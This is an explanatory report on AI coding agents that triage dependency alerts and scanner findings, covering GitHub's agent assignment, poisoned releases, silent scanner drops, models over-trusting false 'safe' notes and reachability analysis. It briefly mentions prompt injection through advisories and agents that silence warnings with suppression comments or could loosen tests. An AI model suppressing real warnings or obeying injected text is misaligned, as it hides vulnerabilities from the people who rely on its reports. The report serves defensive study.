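# AI agents that handle dependency updates and security alerts: risks and safeguards

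## How alerts and updates reach an AI agent

AI coding agents have begun to take over part of the routine work of keeping a software project's third-party code up to date and free of known security flaws. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. It starts after a public database, a scanner and often an older rule-based bot have done their part, and their output is much of the information it has.

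### Packages, versions and registries

Most programs include code that their own developers didn't write. A web shop might take the code for its payment form, date arithmetic and PDF invoices from packages that strangers publish and maintain. Each of these packages is a dependency, direct if the shop's developers declared it and transitive if another package brought it in. Transitive dependencies often outnumber direct ones, and the developers may never have heard of most of them.

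Packages come from a registry, a public download service such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or Maven Central for Java. Two files in the project control what the package manager downloads. The manifest lists the direct dependencies, usually with a range of acceptable versions. The lockfile records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, so that later installations on other machines use the same versions.

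Version ranges rely on a convention called semantic versioning, which uses three-part numbers such as 3.4.0. Maintainers raise the last number for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature that doesn't break existing code, and the first (the major version) for a change that may break code written for the old release. In an npm manifest, the entry ^3.4.0 accepts 3.4.1 and 3.9.0 but not 4.0.0. The numbers only reflect what maintainers intend, though, and a bug-fix release sometimes breaks a project.

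Developers usually change a project through a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can inspect line by line before someone merges it into the default branch, the main copy of the code. A new pull request normally starts an automated build, in which a separate machine installs the dependencies, compiles the program if necessary and runs the project's tests. A passing build is evidence only about the behaviour that the tests cover.

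### What the scanners report

When someone finds a security flaw in a package, it is usually recorded in a published advisory, which lists the affected versions. The code-hosting service GitHub collects these advisories in the GitHub Advisory Database. GitHub's Dependabot service compares them with the packages in each repository (a project's stored code and history) and raises a dependency alert for each match. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts*, this happens when a new vulnerability enters the database and when the project's packages change, for instance after a developer pushes an update.

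The alert links to the affected file, describes the vulnerability and its severity, and gives a fixed version if one exists. A sample record in GitHub's interface documentation concerns Django, a Python web framework. It lists the severity as high, the vulnerable versions as 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.2, and the first patched version as 2.0.2.

The scanner matches a dependency to an advisory by checking its name and whether its version falls within the affected range. It can do this without analysing how the project uses the package, so an alert can be right about the package but irrelevant to the project. Matching by name can also cause false alarms. In 2022 GitHub paused its alerts for malicious packages after users complained of false alarms. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* (2022) traced most of them to attackers publishing packages on the public npm registry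 under the same names as packages that companies kept in private registries. Dependabot did not check which registry a project used, so it warned companies about their own internal code. GitHub's current documentation still warns of a false alarm when an internal package has the same ecosystem, name and version as a malicious public one.

A static analyser, such as GitHub's CodeQL, reads the project's own code without running it and looks for patterns that tend to be dangerous, like text from a web form ending up inside a database command. Its report, called a code finding, typically gives the file and line, the rule that matched and often the path that the untrusted data takes through the program. Because nobody outside the project maintains this code, there is no patched version to install, and somebody has to write the fix. The analyser infers vulnerabilities from patterns, so it may raise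 a false alarm when it fails to detect a check elsewhere in the code that makes the pattern harmless.

GitHub has recently added scanning by a language model. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) describes a scanner for languages and file types that CodeQL does not cover, including PHP, shell scripts and Dockerfiles. Its findings cannot block a merge, and it does not run on pull requests created by Dependabot. Two weeks later, GitHub extended the scanning to whole repositories, where the results appear in the same list as CodeQL's rule-based findings (GitHub, *AI Scan for repositories in public preview*, 2026).

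### One alert, from advisory to merge

In this invented example, a JavaScript web shop makes its PDF invoices with a package called Paperleaf. The shop's manifest accepts ^3.4.0, and its lockfile records 3.4.0. A researcher discovers that a customer can make Paperleaf copy a file from the shop's server into the invoice by entering a specially formed company name. On a Monday, the maintainers publish version 4.1.2, which fixes the flaw, but they do not fix the older 3.x versions.

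The advisory enters the database nine days later. It covers every version from 2.0.0 up to 4.1.2, so Dependabot raises an alert for the shop. Someone has to judge whether the flaw matters there. The alert stays open because the invoices carry company names. If they carried only order numbers, the team might reasonably dismiss it.

Dependabot opens a pull request that moves Paperleaf to 4.1.2, and the build fails. In version 4, the function that makes a PDF returns its result later instead of immediately, and the shop's developers wrote their code for the old behaviour. That code has to change too, so a developer assigns the alert to a coding agent.

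The agent reads the advisory and finds where the shop calls Paperleaf. It stays with version 4.1.2, which has been public for nine days, because the maintainers released 4.2.0 only that morning and hardly anyone has run it. The agent rewrites eleven calls and opens a draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready. Two tests fail, the agent corrects its work, and the next build passes. A developer checks that the agent fixed the code rather than loosening the tests, then merges the change. Dependabot finds 4.1.2 on the default branch and closes the alert as fixed, but the shop remains vulnerable until the team deploys the new build.

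The outcome of an alert or update depends on four decisions: whether to dismiss the alert or keep it, which version to install, whether to install it now or wait, and whether to merge the change or reject it. Each decision can be left to a person, a fixed rule or an agent, and each can be wrong in either direction.

| Decision | One way to be wrong | The other way to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss or keep | A real vulnerability drops off the list of open alerts | A false alarm takes up time and buries other alerts |
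| Which version | The version is still vulnerable, out of date or does not exist | An unnecessarily large jump breaks working code |
| Install now or wait | A malicious release gets in before anyone has caught it | A known flaw stays open to attackers |
| Merge or reject | A faulty change reaches the default branch | A sound fix never arrives |

A malicious release can do its damage while the pull request is still a draft, because the build machine has to install the new version before it can run the tests. An agent that tries out its own fix also has to install it first. GitHub (2026) reported that a growing number of attacks steal credentials during installation, without the package's own code ever running, and gave this as its reason for previewing a "package firewall" in October 2026. The firewall sits between the registries and the build machines or coding agents that download from them,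 and it checks each request against rules set by an administrator. Reviewing the pull request afterwards does not protect against theft during installation.

### What GitHub's agents receive and do

The agent in the Paperleaf story has a real counterpart. In March 2026, GitHub made it possible to assign a dependency alert to a named person, according to its *Dependabot alert assignees are now generally available* (2026). In April, it added coding agents as possible assignees: its own Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

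According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*, an agent assigned to an alert analyses it, including the advisory details and how the repository uses the dependency. The agent opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix and tries to resolve any test failures that the update causes. If a user assigns several agents to one alert, each works independently and opens its own draft for comparison.

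GitHub intends this for cases that Dependabot, its older bot, handles badly. Dependabot opens pull requests that update a vulnerable package to the nearest patched version, which is enough for many alerts. In its announcement, GitHub recommends agents when an upgrade breaks the build, when Dependabot's rules don't cover the situation, and when a package contains malware and no patched version exists. For malware, the agent can downgrade the package to the last version known to be safe.

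GitHub's *Viewing and updating Dependabot alerts* lists four optional settings for the person who assigns an alert to an agent: a written prompt with extra context, a different repository, the choice of model, and a custom agent that the team has configured for specialised tasks. Anyone with write access to the repository can assign an alert, and a program can do so through GitHub's API, so a team could automatically send every new alert to an agent. Some of what the agent then reads, such as advisories and release notes, comes from outsiders, who could include text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection).

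In GitHub's design, the agent's work ends once it has drafted a change. People can dismiss alerts themselves or set "auto-triage rules" that close low-risk ones automatically. GitHub tells users to review the agent's change and confirm that the tests pass before merging, and warns that agents can produce incomplete patches, miss edge cases or introduce new problems. The announcement gives no figure for how often these problems occur. A team can go beyond this design, because a program with sufficient permissions can also dismiss alerts and merge pull requests.

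When an agent cannot produce a fix, it opens no pull request but stays assigned to the alert until a user removes it. The reason for the failure is in the session log, which somebody has to open. This failure is easy to overlook because, in a list of alerts sorted by owner, a vulnerability the agent failed to fix could look much like one in progress. According to GitHub, its organisation-wide security overview does not display assignments, so a manager who looks only there would not find the failure either. A search for open alerts that are assigned to an agent and have no linked pull request would find it.

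GitHub has also let users assign code findings to Copilot since October 2025 (GitHub, 2025). According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), an agent replaced the earlier one-step suggestion in July 2026. It explores the relevant files, proposes a fix, reruns CodeQL and then opens a draft pull request, typically after two to four minutes. Smith (2026) reported in *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can’t Cover* that the feature had left preview by October 2026. The rerun is a useful check for a code finding because it shows that the analyser no longer detects the pattern. There is no real equivalent for a dependency alert, because repeating the version match would show only that the version number has changed. All the evidence that the shop still works has to come from the tests and the reviewer.

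Microsoft has brought the same approach to Azure DevOps, its other platform for hosting code. *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (Jiang, 2026) describes a button on a dependency alert that starts an agent, which writes a pull request with an explanation. Teams can store their own instructions for updating packages and checking compatibility in the repository, and they still decide what to merge.

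From 8 December 2026, GitHub will turn off Dependabot alerts on most repositories that have had no activity for a year and archive their existing alerts. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts will pause on inactive repositories* (2026) cites the rapid growth in discovered vulnerabilities and in alerts as the reason. Any push to a repository turns its alerts back on, but until then an agent that relies on them has none to act on.

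### Vulnerable packages and malicious packages

The vulnerability in Paperleaf was a mistake. Mistakes are the most common cause of vulnerabilities in open-source software, as GitHub noted when it began publishing malware advisories in 2022, but some people publish harmful code on purpose. They may upload a new package under a plausible name, or take over a popular package and release a malicious version. Such releases are largely missing from the usual records. Registries typically remove malware, and it does not qualify for a CVE number, the standard public identifier for ordinary vulnerabilities.

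GitHub therefore handles the two separately. In March 2026 it added optional malware alerts for npm packages, with their own category so that teams can "triage each category on its own terms" (GitHub, *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies*, 2026). In July it began importing reports from a shared collection that the Open Source Security Foundation maintains (GitHub, *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems*, 2026). Coverage now extends to eight package ecosystems, including PyPI, Maven and Go (GitHub, *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*).

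The separation matters because delay increases one risk and reduces the other. Once an advisory is public, attackers can use it to target projects still on the old version, which argues for updating quickly. A compromised release, however, is most dangerous when it is new, because nobody has examined it yet. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says such releases are usually caught within hours, and cites compromised versions of Axios, ua-parser-js and Solana's web3.js library. A project that waits a few days will avoid most attacks of this kind without having to detect them itself.

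Instructions that protect only against poisoned releases or only against unpatched flaws make the other danger worse. An agent told to keep every package on its latest version will promptly install a poisoned release. Requiring it to wait a week before installing any release leaves published flaws open for that week, even when a fix is available. Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days after a release before opening a routine version update, but it opens security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

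That rule does not fully remove the conflict, since a security fix is itself a new release. In the Paperleaf story, the team avoided this problem because the advisory was slow, and the fix had already been public for nine days when the alert arrived. If both had appeared on the Monday, the team would have had to choose between keeping a flaw that attackers could already read about and installing a release that almost nobody had tried.

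## What a scanner's silence and its assurances are worth

An agent that judges an alert gets many of its facts from scanners. In the Paperleaf example, it might run a code scanner on the shop's invoice module before deciding whether the alert matters. If the scan finds nothing, the agent may conclude that customers' text never reaches the package in a dangerous form. If the scanner notes that an earlier line already cleans the company name, the agent may treat the question as settled. Either conclusion can be wrong, which could lead the agent to dismiss a real vulnerability.

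### Three meanings of an empty report

*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) gives three possible explanations for a report without findings. The code may be clean. The scanner's language model may have read vulnerable code and judged it safe. Or the software around the model may have left out the vulnerable code before the model ran, or discarded a finding afterwards. The report usually looks the same in all three cases.

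Evron looked for losses of this last kind in 12 open-source scanners built around language models, including tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cisco and Visa. Evron helps maintain two of the 12, OpenAnt and raptor, and examined those most closely. Evron read each tool's source code at a fixed version and, where a loss depended on how the program behaved, ran that stage on a planted example. The review found 13 points where a scanner can lose a real vulnerability.

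| Stage of the scan | What can drop out |
|---|---|
| Choosing files | Files of an unrecognised type; files whose path or text contains a certain keyword; files that a pull request deletes or leaves unchanged |
| Tracing how the code connects | Code the parser cannot read; calls whose number of arguments looks wrong; functions that share a name with a built-in one; code that a framework starts by itself |
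| Running the checks | Whatever lies beyond a size or time limit; rules that no configuration turns on; lines with a comment that switches warnings off |
| Confirming and storing findings | Findings that a second check rejects or cannot read; changes hidden by an old cached result; new findings merged into old, closed ones |

Some of these losses are almost comically mundane. One scanner skipped every file whose path contained "log", which excluded `auth/login.py`.

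A better model does not help with any of this, because the surrounding software controls what the model receives and what happens to its answer. According to Evron, OpenAnt's rule-based stages remove 96.4% of functions before a model runs. Most of those functions may well be irrelevant, and removing them keeps the scan affordable, but the model cannot analyze a function that the rules removed by mistake.

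Evron's catalogue does not measure how often such losses occur in real repositories. Six of the 13 occurred silently in only one tool, and three more in only two. Evron told the maintainers before publishing, and many of the faults, including those in OpenAnt and raptor, have since been fixed. The cases below are therefore better read as things to check in any scanner than as a current list of defects. Someone who writes code that a scanner will check could also exploit such gaps. In one demonstration, six scanners dropped the same vulnerable file before its code reached their models, five of them without notice.

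### When a drop counts as silent

Evron calls a drop silent if no output that reaches the user discloses it. These outputs are the report, the results file, the comment on the pull request, the exit status (the code a program returns when it stops) and any other file the documentation names as output. Console messages and log entries do not count, because someone who reads the report never sees them. To disclose a drop, at least one output that counts must name the dropped item or give a number of skipped items that rose because of the drop and that a reader can trace to that item. A decrease in the total number of scanned files from eight to seven is not enough.

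Visa's scanner passes this test when it leaves out a test directory, because its report lists the excluded directory with a count. OpenAnt failed it for files of an unrecognised type. Its total was one lower, and the only message about skipped files went to the console.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review leaves findings in Markdown documentation files out of the comment it posts on a pull request, but writes them in full to its results file. Evron counts this as disclosed. The test is lenient here, because an agent that reads only the comment would miss those findings. A team therefore has to check which of the scanner's outputs its agent receives.

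### How ordinary scans lose findings

**Stale caches.** Scanners store earlier results because calling a model takes time and money. The scanner raptor stored each verdict under the exact request it had sent, including the model's name, the instructions and the code, and by default these entries never expired. Suppose raptor examines a function in March and stores the verdict "clean". In June the maintainers improve the scanner without changing the wording of that request. The next scan builds the same request, so it returns the stored verdict from March.

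Dependency updates could cause a similar problem. An upgrade can change Paperleaf without changing the shop's invoice function, so a scanner that stores its verdict under the function's text alone would keep the old verdict. Capital One's VulnHunter had a cruder version of this fault. Its resume option skipped any repository that already had a results file, even if the code had changed since. When Evron ran VulnHunter with that option on such a repository, it scanned nothing.

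**Scan limits.** OpenAnt has an option that limits how much code it analyses. It ranks the code by priority and examines the top items. In the version Evron studied, it dropped the rest without notice.

Dependabot also raises no alerts for manifests that GitHub does not process. GitHub skips manifests larger than 10 MB and those in directories whose names suggest vendored code (copies of other people's packages stored inside the project). By default, it processes at most 150 manifests per repository. A company that keeps 200 small services in one repository could therefore have about 50 whose dependencies GitHub does not check. GitHub documents these limits, but an agent that reads only the alerts cannot tell a manifest without known vulnerabilities from one that GitHub never processed.

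Some scanners treat code as safe when they can't parse the model's reply. The carmaker Rivian's ai-sast accepted a finding only if the reply began with "TRUE". If the model wrote "Yes, this is exploitable" and described the flaw correctly, the scanner recorded no vulnerability. Two research tools had the same weakness: iris turned any reply it couldn't parse into an empty result, and RepoAudit required a line starting with "Answer:". A reply cut off halfway would have the same effect.

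A second check can also discard a correct answer that the scanner read correctly. raptor downgraded any confident finding that only the model supported, and left it out of the graded results. If the model had marked the same finding "suspicious" instead, it would have stayed in.

Vercel's deepsec compared each new finding with stored ones, and if the type and title matched, it treated the new finding as a duplicate and kept the old status. Suppose a team fixes a database flaw in January and marks it as fixed, and a developer accidentally removes the fix in May. The scanner detects the flaw again but matches it to the January record, which is still marked as fixed. The scan finishes successfully, and the finding is missing from the count, the pull-request comment and the exported results.

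The label "false positive" worked the same way, which is especially concerning when an agent assigns the labels. An agent might correctly dismiss a finding because the program checks the input elsewhere. If someone later deletes that check, the dismissal becomes wrong, but a scanner that matches findings only by type and title will keep applying it.

### Comments that switch warnings off

Many static analysers let developers silence a warning by writing a comment in the code. Semgrep's comment is `nosemgrep` and SonarQube's is `NOSONAR`. Developers use these comments to stop a false alarm from reappearing at every build. Because the comment is part of the source code, it also silences the warning for everyone who scans the project later.

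Whether anyone can still see the decision depends on the settings. Semgrep's own platform records the finding with the status "Ignored". According to Semgrep, the command-line option `--disable-nosem` turns off the handling of these comments. Cisco's ai-deep-sast ran Semgrep without that option, and Evron found neither the suppressed findings nor a count of them in the tool's reports. Microsoft's C++ analyser lets developers attach a written justification to a suppression, but the results file includes suppressed warnings and their justifications only if the user sets an extra option (Microsoft, 2025).

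Agents can now write suppression comments. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether each SonarQube warning about Java code is real, then fixes the real ones and suppresses the others in the code. The agent is instructed to prefer a `NOSONAR` comment on a single line over an annotation that covers a whole method or class, because a broad annotation might also hide warnings about code added later. Even a `NOSONAR` comment silences every warning on its line, including warnings the agent never considered.

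CodeCureAgent accepts a change if the project still builds, the warning has disappeared without new ones appearing, and the tests pass. These checks are sensible for a fix, but they provide almost no evidence that a suppression is justified. A suppression comment removes the warning without changing how the program runs, so it should pass all three checks whether or not the agent was right to call the warning false.

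Suppressions written by people already stay in code after the reason for them is gone. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects. In the ten projects they studied in detail, 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid anything. Of the 1,537 suppressions they followed over time, 59 later hid new warnings, at least 184 in total, probably unintentionally. One comment at the top of a file originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the code. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person edited the file when the suppression was added and another when the new warnings appeared.

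That is only about 4% of the suppressions they followed, and most of the warnings concerned style rather than security, but the mechanism is the same for a security warning. An agent that adds suppressions faster than people review them would create more places where it can happen.

### When the scanner says that code is safe

Scanners also report whether code has particular protections, such as a check on the length of an input. An alarm means the scanner found a protection missing, and an assurance means it found the protection in place. Either can be wrong, so an agent has to decide which reports to believe.

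Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated aids. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether language models have a similar tendency when they read an analyser's notes. It used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset that pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions. A model that understands the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one.

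Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser, which lists risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array. For each operation it notes which conditions the code guarantees and which it does not. They then asked models to judge the same functions under six conditions:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations that the patch affects
- only true notes about other operations
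- for vulnerable functions, a false assurance that the missing check exists
- for patched functions, a false alarm that the check added by the patch is missing

A model could disprove the false notes by reading the function. According to one note, line 12 checked a value, but that line contained only `return -1;`. The study covered 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies, though not every model ran under every condition.

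True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points in the two configurations that Liu and Gao tested with all the notes. Limiting the notes to the relevant operations gave slightly larger gains, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

The effect of a false note depended heavily on its direction. For the four configurations in the first part of the study, the table compares the share of correct verdicts under a false note to the share under true notes about the same operations.

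| Model | Vulnerable functions: true notes → false assurance | Patched functions: true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning (smaller sample) | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with true notes. Liu and Gao later tested seven newer models, and four of them also detected significantly fewer vulnerabilities. The largest drop was 19 points, in both glm-5.2 and kimi-k3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it for some models.

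The models' written answers suggest why. A model typically went to the line, found the check and cleared the function when it was told that the check was missing, but it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on when told that a check was present. By a conservative automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. For the most part, then, the model could recognise a false assurance but did not look for one during a normal audit. Part of the gap may still be due to difficulty, since it takes more work to establish that a check is absent than to find one that exists. Consistent with this, the share of functions for which the model refuted every false alarm was higher than the share for which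 it refuted every false assurance.

### Testing the pattern on other models

The table also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of trust in the notes. qwen-plus called most functions vulnerable whatever it read. It therefore had little room to be swayed by an alarm, and an assurance rarely changed its mind. Liu and Gao dealt with this by measuring how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

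$$A = \left[P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})\right] - \left[P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})\right]$$

*A* compares the effect of false assurances on vulnerable functions with the effect of false alarms on patched ones. It is zero if a model follows both equally and positive if it follows false assurances more.

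They developed this measure after seeing the results for the first four configurations, so those results could not fairly test it. They then wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis before running the seven newer models. The average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven. On average, false assurances made a "safe" verdict 11 points more likely, while false alarms made a "vulnerable" verdict 6 points less likely. The exception, kimi-k2.6, flagged nearly everything and did not respond to either false assurances or false alarms. No outside party recorded the date of the written plan, so it is a somewhat weaker safeguard than a public registration.

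*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a related bias in eight models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers told each model that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code as either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", without giving a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions after the label "VULNERABLE" than after "SAFE", but it also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the harmless ones. GPT 5.2 moved about nine points in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that such labels change how readily a model flags code but do not make it better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code.

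In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, an unexplained alarm usually led to more false alarms, while in Liu and Gao's, a specific alarm often led the model to the right answer. A likely reason is that a model can check a claim about a specific line of code but can only accept or reject a bare verdict. That would favor giving an agent specific claims with line numbers and leaving out summary verdicts such as "passed" or "safe", though neither study tested this change directly.

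The team's own instructions can have a similar effect. When Shahriar and colleagues told models that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms, detection of the vulnerable C and C++ functions fell by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. A team tired of false alarms might easily write a similar instruction.

### Why a warning in the prompt is not enough

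Liu and Gao found no clear benefit from several versions of the simplest remedy, telling the model (deepseek-chat) not to trust the notes. Asking it to quote the relevant code before relying on a note gave a gain that was not statistically significant. Printing the source line next to each claim did not help either, even though the line plainly contradicted the false notes. Removing all assurances gave no protection and reduced vulnerability detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

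Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as something "to verify", and accuracy under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on 83 functions. They had picked this prompt as the best of four on the same functions, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. When they repeated the test on new pairs of functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily have been chance. A team that tunes its agent's prompt on a few dozen old alerts could overestimate the benefit in the same way.

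After that failure, they moved the checking out of the audit. In the final version, the model checks the analyser's claims against the function in a separate call, without being asked whether the function is vulnerable. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it. The model that performs the audit then receives the confirmed claims, the unclear ones marked as unconfirmed, and a list of the refuted ones.

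Liu and Gao finalized this design before testing it once on 300 new pairs. For deepseek-chat, accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and accuracy with relevant true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, the only other model tested, accuracy under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, but the gain was not statistically significant. In earlier development tests, deleting the refuted claims without comment helped less than listing them as contradicted.

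Even with this check, deepseek-chat missed about a third of the vulnerable functions, so the method reduces one source of error but does not make the model a reliable auditor. It also doubles the number of model calls.

The separate check is poorly suited to filtering alarms, because it wrongly refuted 45% of the true concerns that the analyser raised, compared with only 2% of the true assurances. Yet current engineering advice tends to aim second checks at alarms. Cloudflare, for example, recommends using one model to find vulnerabilities and a different one to validate them, partly to eliminate false positives. Liu and Gao's results suggest that assurances need at least as much checking as alarms.

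All of the study's evidence comes from C and C++ functions, mostly no longer than 150 lines, that the models saw in isolation with notes from an analyser built for the experiment. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. A coding agent can open other files and run tests, which gives it more ways to discover that an assurance is false, but the study did not examine whether it would use them. The study also did not cover dependency alerts. A claim that the shop never calls the vulnerable part of Paperleaf is also an assurance, and it seems sensible to treat it with the same caution until someone tests it.

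### What to check before the agent acts

A team can build most of the following into the program that passes scanner output to the agent. The parts about coverage are based on Evron's recommendations, and the part about assurances is based on Liu and Gao's experiment.

1. **Ask for a record of what the scanner skipped.** It should list the skipped files and findings with reasons, in a file that the agent receives. A scanning workflow from Trail of Bits, a security company, reads the exit code of every scan and writes a file listing the scans that ran, failed or were skipped. That covers whole scans but not individual files. In the version that Evron studied, the company's Semgrep workflow reported how many files it had scanned without naming those it left out. If a scanner provides no record, the team can compare its file count with the number of source files in the repository. A large unexplained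 difference means that the empty report covers only part of the code.

2. **Record failures as unresolved.** The agent needs a status for "not analysed" that is separate from "no finding". Timeouts, unreadable replies and code beyond a scan limit belong there, as do cached results from an older version of the scanner. None of them should count as a reason to close an alert. Evron advises clearing caches and rescanning after each scanner update, and running full scans as well as scans of individual pull requests.

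3. **Keep suppressions visible.** A periodic scan with suppression comments disabled will show what they currently hide. If an agent adds such a comment, a person should approve it as a dismissal, since a passing build is no evidence for it. When a finding reappears after someone marked it as fixed or false, the scanner should reopen it.

4. **Check assurances in a separate call.** Before an agent dismisses an alert, the program should extract each claim of safety on which the decision depends and have a model compare it with the code. Suppose the agent wants to dismiss the Paperleaf alert because a scanner's note says that line 40 removes special characters from company names. The separate call receives the code and that one claim, without the proposed dismissal. If line 40 only removes spaces at the end of the name, the claim comes back as refuted, the agent sees it listed as contradicted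 by the code, and the alert stays open. If the cleaning supposedly happens in a file that the call did not receive, the answer should be "unclear", and the alert stays open until someone has read that file.

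## Deciding whether a dependency alert can be dismissed

In the samples that researchers have checked by hand, most dependency alerts were false alarms. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) examined 113 alerts from two popular scanners in 16 open-source projects and confirmed only nine. Ten of the others were for activesupport, a large Ruby library, in a project that never imported the vulnerable modules.

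An agent that dismissed all 113 alerts would have been right 92% of the time while missing every real vulnerability. The miss rate, the share of real vulnerabilities that a triage step wrongly dismisses, is therefore more informative than accuracy.

A careful reviewer can ask five questions about an alert, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to answer. Does the project have the vulnerable version installed? Does the package run in production? Can the project reach the vulnerable code? Are attackers exploiting the flaw? Does a fix exist? A well-supported "no" to any of the first three can justify a dismissal. The last two affect how urgent the alert is and what to do about it, but a "no" to either doesn't justify dismissing it.

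### Installed, and running in production

A lockfile is better evidence of the installed version than a manifest is. Zhou and colleagues tried two scanning tools on Gym, a Python library from OpenAI whose requirements file listed 15 direct dependencies. The tools recognised only the five with an exact version number. After the researchers generated a lockfile, both tools found the same 32 packages.

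A lockfile generated today records the versions the package manager would choose now, but a server built earlier may run different ones. An npm lockfile can also contain several versions of one package, because different dependencies may need different versions. The reviewer therefore has to check every entry for the affected package in the lockfile that produced the deployed build.

Agents can miss a real risk by checking the wrong version of a library. In *SCARVA*, Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked agents whether known flaws in C and C++ libraries endangered the applications that used them. The researchers reviewed 32 assessments of applications that were affected. In nine, the agent had examined a newer, fixed version of the code and concluded that the application was safe. One agent inspected OpenSSL 4.0 when the case concerned version 1.1.1m.

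Other models wrote 28 reviews of those nine assessments, and every review rated the verdict as correct. The reviewing models saw only a record of the agent's work, so they did not catch that its argument, though sound, was about the wrong version. Neither the prompt nor the repository setup ensured that the agent examined the right version. A simple program could address this by reading the version from the deployed lockfile and giving the agent the matching source code.

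It is harder to tell from a file whether the package runs in production. GitHub labels some alerts "Development", for packages such as test runners and code formatters, based on how the project declares the package. A flaw that lets visitors crash a web server hardly matters in a formatter that only processes the team's own files. But front-end developers sometimes declare a package as a development dependency and still ship its code to browsers, because a build tool copies it into the finished site. Development packages also run on build machines, which may hold credentials, so a flaw that lets an attacker run code can matter there too.

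### How reachability analysis works

Reachability means that the project can execute the vulnerable code in a dependency. To test for it, an analyser builds a call graph, a map in which each function is a point and each call from one function to another is an arrow. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the entry points where execution can begin, such as the program's main function or the code that answers a web request.
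2. Read the source code and draw an arrow from each function to every function it might call, including those inside dependencies.
3. Mark the vulnerable functions, using the advisory or the code that the fix changed.
4. Follow the arrows from the entry points and see whether any route arrives at a marked function.

In the Paperleaf example, the route might run from the shop's checkout page to its invoice function and then to the Paperleaf function that copies files. A reviewer can check such a route line by line. The analyser may not determine whether the conditions along the route can all hold at once, so the route may still be harmless.

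"Not reachable" is the less certain answer because it requires that no route exists, so missing a single call can make it wrong. Some calls are hard to find by reading code. With reflection, the program picks a function by name while it runs, perhaps from a settings file. With dynamic loading, it loads extra code at start-up, such as any plugins it finds in a folder. With framework callbacks, the framework calls a function the developers wrote, so no line in the project calls it.

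Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, checked static analysis's "unreachable" verdicts by running the programs. They built call graphs of two Python command-line tools with Joern, an open-source code analyser, and recorded which functions ran. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of the 123 "unreachable" functions ran, as did 19 of 24 in Sublist3r, which searches for subdomains. The analysis had also marked five security findings in asciinema as not reachable, and all five were in functions that ran.

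These rates don't generalize to all Python programs, because the researchers chose two small programs for which Joern's graph disagreed with a hand-made one. They also studied the programs' own code rather than dependency alerts, though any route to a dependency starts in that code. asciinema stores the code for each command ("record", "play") as a value and later calls whatever code is stored. Joern missed those calls and any code reachable only through them. Restoring four arrows to the graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

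The researchers also tried a rule that changed "not reachable" to "unknown" when the code around the target looked incompletely mapped. It caught 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema but none of the five security findings. The call missing from the map could be several steps upstream of the target, outside the code the rule checked.

Tools differ in how they present this uncertainty. *CAPE* (2026) describes a prioritisation system that takes a negative answer to mean that the component is not exploitable. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes one that labels direct calls "strong" and inferred calls "weak". Semgrep can return "undetermined", but according to *FIKA* (2026), some of its rules check only whether the library is present, which adds nothing to the original alert. A team should find out what a tool's result is based on before letting an agent act on it.

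A program's settings can also make a reachable flaw harmless. MongoDB 8.2.6 includes a vulnerable version of the compression library Brotli and could reach the flaw, but it does not use Brotli for network messages by default. Barsch and colleagues therefore classed MongoDB as not affected in its default configuration.

### How often tools and agents miss real vulnerabilities

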